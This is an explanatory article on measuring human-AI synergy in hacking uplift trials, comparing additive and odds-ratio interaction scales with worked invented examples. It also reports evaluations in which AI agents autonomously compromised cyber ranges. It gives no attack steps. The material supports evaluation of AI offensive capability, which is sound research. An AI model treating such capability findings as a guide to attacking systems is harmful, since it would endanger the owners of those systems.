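# Additive and odds-ratio measures of human-AI synergy in hacking trials

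## What does it mean for a human and an AI agent to interact in a hacking trial?

Human-AI synergy in hacking is the extent to which a person and an AI system working together break into computers more often than expected from their separate contributions. Researchers can look for it in hacking trials, experiments in which some people attack test systems with AI help and others without it. The results matter to AI developers and governments because a model that mainly helps beginners poses a different danger from one that mainly helps professionals. Researchers can calculate the expected success rate by adding differences in probability or by multiplying odds ratios, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same trial even when both calculations are correct.

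Such trials are one type of human uplift study. Uplift is the gain in success that access to an AI system gives a person. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methods of these studies.

### Operators, targets and flags

The operator is the human who attacks the target. An agent is an AI system that plans and runs hacking steps with software tools, with or without a person directing it. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, because the operator still has to carry out each step. The experimenters pick a target, set a time limit and decide beforehand what counts as a successful intrusion. This is usually gaining administrator control of a machine or capturing a flag, a secret string of text that the operator should be able to reach only by exploiting a weakness. Each attempt is recorded as a success or a failure (its intrusion success),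 and the basic result of the trial is the share of attempts that succeed.

Flags come from capture-the-flag contests, which are used both for competition and for teaching security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format: every team receives the same challenges, each with a description and some files or a live service to attack, and every flag earns points according to its difficulty. The paper's own contest ran for 24 hours on a university campus and had 17 challenges, all newly written, which lowered the risk that a model had already seen a published solution. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a larger contest, NeuroGrid, which ran for 72 hours on the commercial training platform Hack The Box and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty.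 A team's points total is a weighted sum of many yes-or-no outcomes, so estimating success probabilities requires the results for individual flags.

The other common setting is a simulated network, or cyber range, where the attacker must chain many steps together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two ranges for its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Designers may plant a route for the attacker to find, but they do not have to. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models compromised a hardened AISI network with no planted route and no human operator. Experimenters also have to decide how much progress counts as success. An attacker who completes 20 of 32 steps would succeed if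 success means reaching step 15, but would fail if it means taking the whole network.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose a trial recruits novices and experts, and some of each work with an agent while the rest work without one. That makes four groups, or cells, each with its own probability of intrusion success:

| | Without agent | With agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | p00 | p01 |
| Expert | p10 | p11 |

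In the success rates p00, p01, p10 and p11, the first digit marks an expert operator and the second marks access to the agent, so p01 is the success rate of novices who have the agent. Epidemiologists use the same notation for two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, and VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* bases its account of interaction on these four numbers. The agent's uplift is p01 − p00 for novices and p11 − p10 for experts.

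*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, which comes fairly close to this design. The trial recruited 157 participants in different skill tiers, gave half of them access to AI tools and asked all of them to complete three attack chains from end to end. However, the AI tools were chatbots rather than agents, and the more skilled participants were "technical" people, some with a background in cybersecurity, who were well short of being professional attackers.

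The meaning of "expert" is flexible in other studies too. Tang and colleagues asked 41 of their contestants to rate their own knowledge, and 12 reported none, 10 were novices, 16 were intermediates and only 3 were experts. They then counted the intermediates as having high expertise, which raised that group from 3 people to 19. Sorting the same people by contest experience would have produced different groups, since eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier contests, although nearly all of those eight claimed at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. A p10 from one trial and a p10 from another may therefore describe very different operators.

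The choice of target matters as much. Almost nobody in the RAND trial completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and when all four cells are near zero there is little to compare. Targets can also be too easy for newer agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent. It solved every one in under an hour with very little human guidance, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. Repeating the trial with that agent would presumably push both p01 and p11 towards 100%, leaving almost no difference between novices and experts who use it on those targets.

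A second design compares a human alone, an agent alone and the two together. A problem with this design is that the pair may beat the human but still do worse than the agent.

### Probability, odds and the measures of effect

In an invented trial, novices without the agent succeed in 5% of attempts and experts in 20%. With the agent, novices succeed in 25% and experts in 50%. The two expert rates are enough to illustrate each quantity used to compare cells.

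| Quantity | Definition | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, or risk | successes ÷ attempts | 20 successes in 100 attempts = 20% |
| Odds | p ÷ (1 − p) | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Log-odds | natural logarithm of the odds | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Risk difference | one probability minus another | 50% − 20% = 30 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | one probability ÷ another | 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | one odds ÷ another | 1.00 ÷ 0.25 = 4 |

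Epidemiologists use "risk" to mean the probability of an outcome, usually a disease, whether or not the outcome is bad. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so odds of 0.25 mean one success for every four failures, and a 50% chance means odds of 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds (0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20).

Odds have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, and their logarithms have no lower limit either. On the log-odds scale, a 50% chance is 0, a 20% chance is −1.39 and an 80% chance is +1.39. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects on this scale. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, which is why the model's effects are expressed as odds ratios.

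The last three rows of the table describe the same improvement, from 20% to 50%. Experts with the agent succeed two and a half times as often as experts without it, but people often misread the odds ratio of 4 as meaning four times as often. When success is rare, the risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. VanderWeele and Knol note that researchers often use 10% as the threshold for "rare", and that the outcome has to be rare in all four cells. A hacking trial with targets that people can actually break into will often not meet this condition.

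### Interaction as a departure from a rule

Each of these measures describes the agent's effect on one group. Interaction is the difference between the outcome when two factors are present together and the outcome that a stated rule predicts from the effect of each factor alone.

*Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) uses a fictitious example to show how much the expected joint effect of two factors depends on the rule for combining their separate effects. People exposed to neither factor have a 4% risk of a disease. Factor A alone raises the risk to 8%, and factor B alone raises it to 12%. If the effects add, A contributes 4 percentage points and B contributes 8, so the risk for people exposed to both should be 16%. If the risk ratios multiply, A doubles the risk and B triples it, so the risk for both should be six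 times 4%, or 24%. Multiplying the odds ratios instead (2.09 by 3.27) predicts a risk of about 22%.

If the observed risk is 20%, it is 4 percentage points above the additive rule's prediction, which counts as synergism, but below the prediction of either multiplying rule, which counts as antagonism. Kowall and colleagues use 20% to illustrate both synergism on the additive scale and antagonism on the multiplicative scale.

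Put expertise in the place of A and the agent in the place of B and the same thing holds for hacking. "The expert and the agent showed synergy" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the rule. Two rules will do most of the work. Under the first, the two effects add in probability, and the departure from it is

additive interaction = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

Grouping the terms as (p11 − p10) − (p01 − p00) makes it easier to read: it is the experts' uplift minus the novices' uplift, in percentage points. Zero means that the agent adds the same number of points to both groups. The second rule has the effects multiply in odds, and the departure from it is

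odds-ratio interaction = (agent's odds ratio among experts) ÷ (agent's odds ratio among novices).

Here a value of 1 means no interaction, and a value above 1 means a positive interaction. Both formulas are symmetric. For example, the first gives the same number if calculated as the advantage of experts over novices when everyone has the agent, minus that advantage when nobody does.

Neither the additive nor the odds-ratio measure shows how the operator and the agent worked together. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, points out that an interaction on the risk-difference, risk-ratio or odds-ratio scale need not correspond to any interaction in the mechanism. A positive additive interaction could occur when an expert steers the agent past its errors at every turn, or when an expert starts the agent and then works on a different part of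 the target, and one would have to read the logs to tell which happened.

### Why trials can assign the agent but seldom the expertise

The term "interaction" is also ambiguous about causation. VanderWeele distinguishes interaction from effect modification, two ideas that researchers often confuse. In his strict sense, interaction concerns what would happen if the experimenter intervened on both factors, while effect modification means that the effect of a single intervention differs between groups that the experimenter only observes.

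Write Y(s, a) for the outcome if somebody could set an operator's skill to s and access to the agent to a, with 1 for expert or access and 0 for novice or no access, and write E for the average over all operators. On the risk-difference scale there is interaction when

E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(1,0)] ≠ E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(0,0)].

For effect modification only access is set, so the outcome is Y(a), and the averages run over the people who happen to be experts or novices:

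E[Y(1) − Y(0) | expert] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | novice].

Effect modification can occur without interaction. VanderWeele illustrates this with a randomised trial of a blood pressure drug that works better for people with one hair colour. Hair colour is associated with a genotype that influences how well the drug works, but it has no effect on blood pressure itself, so dyeing a patient's hair would change nothing.

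Most hacking trials are like the drug trial, in that an experimenter can randomly assign access to an agent but not expertise. The experimenter can even switch the agent on and off for the same person. IARPA (2025), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored an experiment without AI that varied conditions within each person in this way. Each of 34 operators, working alone, attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions, one of which contained a trigger meant to exploit a bias in their judgement. The missions differed so that what an operator learned in the first session would help less in the second. An agent could replace the trigger with little change to the design. Expertise takes years to acquire, and nobody can remove it for an hour. An experimenter could instead give a random half of the novices a training course, but that would measure the effect of the course,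 which is probably a poor substitute for years of experience.

When a trial randomises the agent and groups operators by the skill they arrive with, comparing novices with experts can support the claim that the agent's effect differs by skill level (effect modification), but not that skill causes the difference. The cause may instead be experience with AI, if skilled operators also have more of it. In the contest that Tang and colleagues ran, some participants who knew little about hacking but had solved many security problems with AI reached competitive scores, while others with intermediate hacking knowledge and little experience of AI solved few challenges. If experts in a trial gain more from the agent than novices do, the reason may be that they have spent more time using such tools. In that case, teaching novices to write exploits would do little to raise the uplift, while teaching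 them to direct an agent might raise it a lot.

A real interaction can also be hidden. VanderWeele describes a case where a weight-loss drug and exercise do interact, but the children who exercise more also eat more sugar. The two effects cancel, so the drug seems to work equally well for active and inactive children. Something similar could happen with hackers if the people who become experts are also, for unrelated reasons, the least inclined to rely on AI.

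The difference between effect modification and interaction matters more for some questions than others. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a randomised housing programme for homeless adults that might work better for those with part-time jobs. That result would be enough to decide whom to offer the programme. It wouldn't show that finding people jobs would make the programme work better, because employment may only be a marker of better mental health. Similarly, a developer who wants to know which existing users gain most from an agent needs only effect modification, but a forecast of what attackers could do if they trained harder requires interaction in the strict sense. The formulas for additive and odds-ratio interaction are the same in both cases, and in practice people say "interaction" for both, so researchers reporting a trial have to make clear which one they mean.

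Contests are still weaker evidence because the organisers usually assign neither factor. In NeuroGrid, 1,337 teams registered as human-only and 156 as AI-agent teams, and the analysis kept the 958 and 120, respectively, that attempted at least one challenge. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (ITPro, 2026) reports other Hack The Box data, in which 68% of the top 25 teams had an agent although agents made up only 2.7% of registered accounts. Agents may have helped teams reach the top, or strong teams may adopt agents sooner. Hack The Box says its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better". With such data, even the agent's effect at a single skill level is uncertain, so any interaction computed from those effects is uncertain too.

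## How can one trial show positive synergy on one scale and negative on another?

There are three ways to measure the agent's effect on each group in the invented trial introduced above (the four-cell example):

| | Without agent | With agent | Uplift | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% (odds 0.053) | 25% (odds 0.333) | 20 points | 5 | 6.33 |
| Expert | 20% (odds 0.25) | 50% (odds 1) | 30 points | 2.5 | 4 |

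The agent raises experts' success rate from 20% to 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points, and novices' from 5% to 25%, a gain of 20. The additive interaction is therefore 30 − 20 = +10 points. But the agent multiplies experts' odds of success by 4 and novices' by 6.33, so the odds-ratio interaction is 4 ÷ 6.33 = 0.63, which is negative synergy because it is below 1.

The signs differ because the two groups start from different success rates. Multiplying the odds by 6.33 takes a novice from 5% to 25%, a gain of 20 points. The same odds ratio would take an expert from 20% to 61.3%, a gain of 41.3 points. The experts actually gained 30 points, more than the novices' 20 but less than the 41.3 needed to match the novices' odds ratio.

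Real data can show the same pattern. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) compares death rates among people with COVID-19 in Italy and Mexico up to June 2020. The rates were 0.9% in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico for people in their forties, and 10.6% and 25.3% for people in their sixties. The gap between the countries was larger for the older group in percentage points (14.7 against 6.6), but larger for the younger group in odds ratios (8.93 against 2.86). The comparison ignores confounders such as how widely each country tested, so it illustrates the arithmetic but is not a good estimate of either health system's effect.

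### The success rate that each rule predicts

Once the other three cells are fixed, each rule gives a single success rate for experts with the agent that counts as no interaction:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate that means no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add in probability | 20% + 25% − 5% | 40% |
| Odds ratios multiply | odds of 0.25 × 6.33 = 1.58, and 1.58 ÷ 2.58 | 61.3% |
| Risk ratios multiply | 20% × 5 | 100% |

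The next table keeps the other three cells as they are and varies the result for experts with the agent.

| Experts with agent | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −5 points | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 50% | +10 points | 0.63 |
| 61.3% | +21.3 points | 1 |
| 70% | +30 points | 1.47 |

Any result between 40% and 61.3% gives a positive additive interaction and a negative odds-ratio interaction. Below 40% both are negative, and above 61.3% both are positive. At exactly 61.3%, there is a synergy of more than 21 points on the additive scale and none on the odds-ratio scale. In a real trial, sampling error makes these boundaries uncertain, so an estimate of 58% with a wide confidence interval would not establish whether the odds-ratio interaction is positive or negative.

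The risk-ratio rule predicts a much higher success rate for experts with the agent. The agent makes novices five times as likely to succeed, and five times the experts' 20% is 100%, so even if experts with the agent always succeeded, that would only count as no interaction. If experts had started at 25%, the rule would have predicted an impossible 125%. Predictions can exceed 100% whenever a risk ratio measured on people who rarely succeed is applied to people who often do.

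### Counting failures instead of successes

On an easier target, synergy can instead be negative on the additive scale and positive on the odds-ratio scale. Suppose that in another invented trial novices succeed in 50% of attempts and experts in 80%, and that with the agent these rates rise to 75% and 95%. The agent adds 25 percentage points for novices and 15 for experts, so the additive interaction is −10 points. Its odds ratio is 3 for novices and 4.75 for experts, so the odds-ratio interaction is 1.58, which is positive synergy because it is above 1.

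This trial is the mirror image of the four-cell example. Its failure rates are 50%, 20%, 25% and 5%, which are the original success rates with the values for novices without the agent and experts with it swapped. The swap doesn't change either interaction, so failures in the mirror trial give an additive interaction of +10 points and an odds-ratio interaction of 0.63. Switching from failures to successes reverses the sign of the first and takes the reciprocal of the second, giving −10 points and 1.58.

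Within a single trial, counting failures instead of successes does not change which group gains more on the additive scale or the odds-ratio scale. In the four-cell example, the agent cuts the failure rate from 95% to 75% for novices and from 80% to 50% for experts. Experts still improve by more percentage points (30 against 20), and novices' odds still improve by a larger factor (6.33 against 4). *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) shows that this holds for any four rates.

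With the risk ratio, which group gains more depends on whether we count successes or failures. If we count successes, novices gain more, because the agent multiplies their success rate by 5 and the experts' by 2.5. If we count failures, experts gain more, because the agent cuts their failure rate to 63% of its earlier level and the novices' only to 79%. A red team that counts break-ins and a defender who counts repelled attacks could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same log, even if both used risk ratios.

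The odds ratio combines the two risk ratios by multiplying the factor by which success becomes more common by the factor by which failure becomes less common. For novices that is 5 × 1.27 ≈ 6.33, and for experts it is 2.5 × 1.6 = 4. The novices' odds ratio is higher because their lead on the success factor is larger than the experts' lead on the failure factor.

Shannin and Brumback prove that if the risk ratio for successes and the risk ratio for failures both show a larger effect in the same group, the risk difference and the odds ratio must also show a larger effect in that group. The additive and odds-ratio scales can therefore conflict only when the two risk ratios show larger effects in different groups, as they do in the four-cell example.

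### Why the rules can seldom hold together

If the agent and expertise both affect the success rate, a trial that shows no synergy on one scale will generally show some on another.

Take the additive and risk-ratio rules first. Write s for the experts' advantage without the agent (p10 − p00) and g for the novices' uplift (p01 − p00). If the effects add, then p11 = p00 + s + g. For the risk ratios to multiply as well, p11 × p00 must equal p10 × p01, which means

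(p00 + s + g) × p00 = (p00 + s) × (p00 + g).

Multiplying out both sides gives the same terms, except that the right-hand side has an extra s × g. Both rules can therefore hold only if s × g = 0, which means that expertise makes no difference without the agent or the agent makes no difference to novices. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) uses the same product in a formula for a different problem. In the four-cell example, s × g is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Dividing this by p00 gives 0.60, the 60-point gap between the additive rule's 40% and the risk-ratio rule's 100%.

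VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with two tables. In the first, p00 is 2%, p10 is 7%, p01 is 5% and p11 is 10%, which gives no additive interaction but a risk-ratio interaction of 0.57, where 1 would mean none. In the second, p10 is 4% instead, which gives a risk-ratio interaction of 1 and an additive interaction of +3 percentage points. They conclude that saying only that two factors interact on some scale is "relatively uninteresting", since it just means that both have an effect.

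The odds-ratio rule needs a separate argument, because it can occasionally hold together with additivity. The odds-ratio interaction is 1 when

p00 × p11 × (1 − p10) × (1 − p01) = p10 × p01 × (1 − p00) × (1 − p11).

If the effects also add, p00 + p11 and p10 + p01 have the same total, which can be called S. Then (1 − p10) × (1 − p01) equals 1 − S + p10 × p01, and (1 − p00) × (1 − p11) equals 1 − S + p00 × p11. Substituting these and cancelling what the two sides have in common leaves

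(1 − S) × (p00 × p11 − p10 × p01) = 0.

One of the two brackets must be zero. The second is zero only when the risk ratios multiply, which under additivity requires one factor to have no effect. If both factors have an effect, S must be 1, which means the novice-alone and expert-with-agent rates add up to 100%, as do the novice-with-agent and expert-alone rates. Shannin and Brumback note this exception, in which the cells lie symmetrically around 50%. For example, rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% have an additive interaction of zero and an odds-ratio interaction of exactly 1. Their risk-ratio interaction is 0.67, so there is still an interaction on that scale.

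When expertise and the agent both raise the success rate, the same algebra shows that the direction of any conflict depends on the sum of two rates, the rate for experts without the agent and the rate for novices with it. If the sum is below 100%, the odds-ratio rule predicts a higher rate for experts with the agent than the additive rule does, so the only possible conflict is a positive additive interaction with a negative odds-ratio interaction. If the sum is above 100%, the only possible conflict is the reverse. The sum is 45% in the four-cell example and 155% in its mirror. The experimenters' choice of target therefore largely determines which conflict can occur, whatever the agent is like, with hard targets allowing the first kind and easy targets the second. Because lung cancer is rare, the well-known data on smoking and asbestos follow the hard-target pattern.

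Risk ratios and odds ratios can also conflict. The epidemiological paper *Distributional interaction* warns that odds ratios can suggest effect modification when the risk ratios are identical, because the odds ratio increasingly overstates the risk ratio as the outcome becomes more common. Suppose an agent doubles the success rate in both groups, from 5% to 10% for novices and from 40% to 80% for experts. The odds ratio is 2.1 for novices and 6 for experts, so the trial shows no interaction in risk ratios, but the experts' odds ratio is 2.8 times the novices'.

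### Removable and crossover interactions

Some interactions have the same sign on every scale, but others are present on one scale and absent on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who has 100 km to travel. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so there is no interaction in kilometres per hour, but there is a large one in hours. Both scales still put the four journeys in the same order from slowest to fastest.

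Loftus (1978) raised this problem for memory researchers in *On interpretation of interactions*. He imagined an experiment in which people's chance of recalling something fell faster under one condition than under another. Whether they also forgot faster depends on how the quality of the stored memory translates into a chance of answering correctly. Loftus drew four possible curves for that relationship, all of them rising. Two preserved the interaction, one made it disappear and one reversed it.

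Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. The interaction in the four-cell example is removable. If its rates of 5%, 20%, 25% and 50% are replaced with scores of 0, 3, 4 and 7, the order stays the same and the agent adds 4 to both groups' scores. These scores have no practical meaning, but they show that we can't tell which group gained more from the order of the four results alone.

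A removable interaction can still matter. If 100 novices and 100 experts each make one attempt with the agent, the expected gain is 20 extra intrusions among the novices and 30 among the experts, and changing the scale doesn't alter those numbers. But the larger gain doesn't show that experts are better at using the agent. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that such an interaction may arise when two effects simply add in some underlying quantity but the measure is not linear in that quantity.

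In a crossover interaction, one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect, and no change of scale that preserves order can remove it. Here are two invented examples:

| | Novice | Novice with agent | Expert | Expert with agent | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent harms experts | 5% | 25% | 50% | 40% | −30 points | 0.11 |
| Novices overtake experts | 5% | 60% | 20% | 50% | −25 points | 0.14 |

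In the top row the agent helps novices and harms experts, perhaps because experts waste time checking its mistakes. Its effect is therefore positive for novices and negative for experts on any scale that preserves the order of outcomes. The size of the interaction can still depend on the scale, but its sign can't.

The reversal in the bottom row is easier to miss because the agent helps both groups. Experts do better than novices without the agent but worse with it. If a graph has access to the agent along the horizontal axis and one line each for novices and experts, the lines cross in this example but not in the one where the agent harms experts. If skill is on the horizontal axis instead, with one line for each access condition, the lines cross only in the example where the agent harms experts. Concluding that an interaction is removable therefore requires drawing the graph both ways or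 checking the direction of both effects.

Crossovers seem to be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics a questionnaire about hypothetical experiments, and only four correctly identified the removable interaction. In a hacking trial where both expertise and the agent help throughout, any interaction will be removable.

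Shannin and Brumback estimated how often measures of effect conflict by drawing four rates at random, anywhere between 0 and 100%, a million times. They compared six measures, including the risk difference, the odds ratio and the risk ratios for both outcomes, and found at least one conflict in about a sixth of the draws. The draws included crossovers, in which at least one factor's effect changes direction, and these can't produce a conflict. Only 8 of the 24 possible orders of four different rates have both factors working in a consistent direction, so about half of the draws that could produce a conflict did. Real trials do not draw their rates at random, as Shannin and Brumback acknowledge, so this is only a rough indication that conflicts are not rare. Even when all four rates were below 10%, the odds ratio and risk difference conflicted in about 8% of draws.

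When the agent appears to have no effect in one group, the trial may have missed a small effect that changes the sign of the odds-ratio interaction. Suppose no novice succeeds with or without the agent, while the agent raises experts' success rate from 10% to 30%. If the agent truly had no effect on novices, the interaction would be positive on any scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that tests have little power to detect small differences when performance is near its floor or ceiling. If the novices' true rates were 0.1% without the agent and 0.5% with it, a trial with 100 novices with the agent and 100 without would more likely than not record no successes among them. The agent's odds ratio would be 5.0 for novices and 3.9 for experts, so the odds-ratio interaction would be negative.

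## Why does scoring an intrusion as yes or no make the scale matter so much?

A yes-or-no result does not show how close an attempt came to succeeding. One operator may fail at the first login page while another runs out of time one command short of the flag, and both count as failures. If an agent improves both operators' work by the same amount, the second may now capture the flag while the first still fails, so only the second operator's score improves.

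Statisticians often explain logistic regression with a model of this kind. Each attempt has an unseen (latent) score for how well it went, which is the sum of a baseline for novices, an amount for expertise, an amount for the agent and some luck that varies from one attempt to the next. The attempt succeeds if its score exceeds the difficulty of the flag. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the probability of success is

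p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = baseline + expertise + agent − difficulty.

Here x is the log-odds of success, so an odds-ratio interaction of 1 means that expertise adds the same amount to x with or without the agent, and likewise for the agent with or without expertise.

A graph of the success probability p against the score x is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Its slope is p × (1 − p), so raising x by 0.1 adds about 0.5 percentage points for an operator who succeeds 5% of the time and about 2.5 points for one who succeeds half the time.

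In the four-cell example, novices without the agent have log-odds of −2.94. Expertise adds 1.56 and the agent adds 1.85. If these effects add up, experts with the agent have log-odds of 0.46, which is the 61.3% that the odds-ratio rule predicted. The additive interaction at that rate is +21.3 points, even though neither expertise nor the agent changes the other's effect on the score. The interaction arises because experts start closer to the steep part of the curve. The example's actual rate for experts with the agent is 50%, or log-odds of 0, so in this model the combination scores slightly lower than it would if the two effects added up. The additive interaction is still +10 points because of the curve.

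### How the difficulty of the flag can set the sign

Suppose expertise still adds 1.56 to the score and the agent still adds 1.85, and only the difficulty of the flag changes. The interactions below are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Difficulty, in log-odds | Novice | Expert | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harder | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% | +0.7 points |
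| 2 harder | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 17.6% | +10.8 points |
| Original | 5% | 20% | 25% | 61.3% | +21.3 points |
| 1.24 easier | 15.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 84.6% | 0 |
| 3 easier | 51.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 97.0% | −22.1 points |
| 6 easier | 95.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | −2.9 points |

The odds-ratio interaction is 1 in every row. The additive interaction is positive for hard flags and negative for easy ones, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly everybody fails or nearly everybody succeeds.

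An attack passes many milestones that could serve as the flag. An operator might first gain a foothold on one machine, then administrator rights on it, then control of the whole network. If the foothold is three log-odds easier than the original flag and control of the network is two log-odds harder, a researcher who counts footholds will report negative synergy of 22 points, while one who counts network takeovers in the same logs will report positive synergy of 11 points. Anyone who chooses the milestone after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the reported synergy is positive or negative.

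Time limits and computing budgets also change the difficulty. On its earlier ranges, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A later AISI study found that raising such caps changes agents' measured capability and how fast the best models appear to progress. In a two-by-two trial, a larger token budget helps only the groups with the agent, so it increases the agent's effect. A longer time limit may help all four groups, though not necessarily equally.

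### The latent score is also an assumption

In the table, the odds ratio stays at 1 while the additive interaction changes sign. The odds ratio stays constant because the model assumes that luck follows a logistic distribution, that it varies equally in all four groups and that one score determines success on every flag. Nobody observes the score, and each of these assumptions could be wrong, so the table does not show that the odds ratio is the better measure.

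If luck follows a normal distribution instead, the separate effects in the four-cell example predict a success rate of 55.1% for experts with the agent, not 61.3%. A trial that found 58% would show positive synergy under the normal distribution but negative synergy under the earlier assumption. We can't tell from the four success rates which assumption is right, because either model, with an interaction term, can fit any four rates exactly.

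The odds-ratio interaction can also change direction with difficulty when luck varies more in one group than in the others. Suppose expertise and the agent add up in the score as before, but luck varies twice as widely among experts with the agent as in the other three groups. This might happen if the agent sometimes takes an expert down a long dead end and sometimes finds a shortcut. On the original flag, experts with the agent now succeed in 55.7% of attempts and the odds-ratio interaction is 0.79, where 1 would mean no interaction. On a flag two log-odds harder, they succeed in 31.6% of attempts and the odds-ratio interaction is 2.2. The average scores show no interaction on either flag.

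The assumption that a single general score determines hacking success looks doubtful for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on short hacking challenges. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored 52% and 51% on evading detection. If the assumption held, an improvement large enough to raise 85% to 100% should have raised the evasion result by much more than one percentage point. Averages over sets of challenges are a rough test, but they suggest that replacing one milestone with another can change which abilities matter as well as how much ability an operator needs.

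The latent-score model still explains well why additive interactions change with task difficulty. It gives much weaker support to the claim that an odds-ratio interaction measures how well people and agents work together, because that claim depends on assumptions that researchers can barely check with yes-or-no results.

### What partial credit changes

Partial-credit scoring records how far each attempt got. It suits AISI's earlier ranges, which AISI describes as sequential attack chains. AISI plots models' progress along one of them, a 32-step corporate network called The Last Ones. Partial credit also helps when a target is too hard, as the harder attack chains in RAND's trial were, because counting steps would still distinguish people who got halfway from people who never got in.

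The average number of steps completed is the sum of the probabilities of completing each step, so the additive interaction in steps is the sum of the additive interactions at each step. For example, operators might have to pass three milestones in order, with difficulties taken from the table: three log-odds easier than the original, the original, and two log-odds harder. The interactions are −22.1, +21.3 and +10.8 percentage points, which add up to +10.0 points, or a tenth of a milestone. Partial credit uses all three results, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

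The additive interaction depends on how many points each milestone earns. If the first earns three points and the others one each, the interaction becomes −0.34 points on the five-point scale. Weighting every step equally is also a choice, and a questionable one when some steps take a minute and others take a day.

Partial credit also allows a limited check of the latent-score model. If one score determines progress and luck varies equally in every group, the odds-ratio interaction should be the same at each milestone, apart from sampling error. A large difference between early and late milestones would be evidence against the model. Similar values would support it but not prove it, since other models could produce them.

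### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try again after a failure, and one success may be all they need. If each try succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Applying this to the four-cell example, with its original 50% for experts with the agent, gives:

| Tries | Novice | Expert | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
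|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% | +10 points | 0.63 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 87.5% | −5 points | 0.89 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 67.2% | 76.3% | 96.9% | −24 points | 1.37 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 99.9% | −44 points | 4.9 |

Only the number of tries changes between the rows, not anyone's ability. With three tries, both interactions are negative. With ten, the additive interaction is negative and the odds-ratio interaction is positive, which reverses the original conflict. The additive interaction falls because repeated tries raise the success rate of novices with the agent to almost 100%, leaving experts with the agent little room to do better. The odds-ratio interaction rises because odds grow very quickly as failure becomes rare, and experts with the agent have odds of 1,023 to 1 after ten tries.

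Claims that an AI model has "solved" a range often use the at-least-once rule, which requires only one successful attempt. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Both models solved the range under this rule, although Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often.

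Independent retries preserve the sign of one comparison, between a team's actual success rate and the independence benchmark. This benchmark is the success rate expected if human and agent each had a separate chance of succeeding and neither affected the other. Novices fail 95% of the time alone and 75% with the agent, so the agent's own failure rate would be 75 ÷ 95, or 78.9%. Experts alone fail 80% of the time, so expert and agent would both fail in 0.80 × 0.789 = 63.2% of attempts, and the benchmark is 36.8%. Experts with the agent actually succeed 50% of the time, about 13 points above the benchmark.

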